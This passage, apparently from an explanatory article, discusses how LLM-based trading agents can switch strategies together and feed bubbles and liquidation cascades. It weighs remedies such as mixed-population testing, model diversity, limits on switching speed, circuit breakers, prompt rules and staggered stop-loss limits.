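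Outside finance, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists network effects and destabilising dynamics among its seven risk factors. Its discussion of network effects includes correlated failures among similar agents.

The official work closest to heuristic switching is *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In the project, language model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with agents that follow simple rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, and test interventions. The project was still under way in June 2026.

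### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy for misleading tests would be to test agents in mixed populations, but there are too many populations to test them all. With 15 models and six places in a market, there are 38,760 possible line-ups, and only 15 of them use a single model. Testers would have to choose the line-ups most likely to cause trouble. For a forecasting agent, these should include a market where most of the other agents follow trends and one where the others change their rule halfway through.

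Using different models should make agents less likely to switch strategies together, but bubbles can still form. In Saxena and colleagues' market of six different models, they formed in about half the runs. Different models may also behave alike if they run in the same software. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that, in live trading, the software framework around a model affected behaviour more than the model itself. If every agent sees the same list of rising assets, replacing half the models may change little.

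Instructions and settings matter for the same reason. In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, agents that followed momentum and had the highest trading frequency held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of forced liquidations. In a forced liquidation, the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up too much of the money behind it. An operator could limit how many accounts use that combination, whichever model they run on.

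Limiting the speed of change works well in the six-agent illustration. If only one agent may switch per period, the first switch to trend following moves the price to 62.6, compared with 75.7 without the limit, and the lone switcher's poor result discourages the others. The limit also does little harm when switching is useful. If the agents abandon trend following one at a time after the peak, the price six periods later is about 93, compared with 105 if they all switch at once and 18 if none do. However, the illustration covers only one simple market, and after a lasting change in fundamentals the same limit would keep agents on an outdated rule for longer.

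Exchanges also limit speed with circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. Breeden asks whether markets need similar guardrails against faulty AI models. But a pause doesn't change the agents' rules, so they may resume the same trades afterwards. Adrian also warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Giving agents random review times would be an easy addition, since it would spread out their switches without preventing any of them.

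Attempts to correct agents through their prompts have had mixed results. One sentence in a prompt can enlarge or shrink a bubble in simulated stock trading, but *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that prompt rules changed how much agents invested, not what they bought. Barton and colleagues tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to state how far the price could move before a forced liquidation. The agents did so in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and the requirement didn't change their position sizes. Agents that stated the distance were liquidated more often (5.8% versus 1.2%), probably because those planning aggressive trades were more likely to state it.

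Barton and colleagues calculated that closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by an average of 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing very large losses, though the fleet would still have lost money. But this calculation assumes the sales don't move the price. If thousands of agents had the same 2% limit, one fall in price could trigger all their sales at once and push the price down further. Operators could reduce that risk by giving agents different limits, and could test how much variation is enough in a simulated market where orders move prices.
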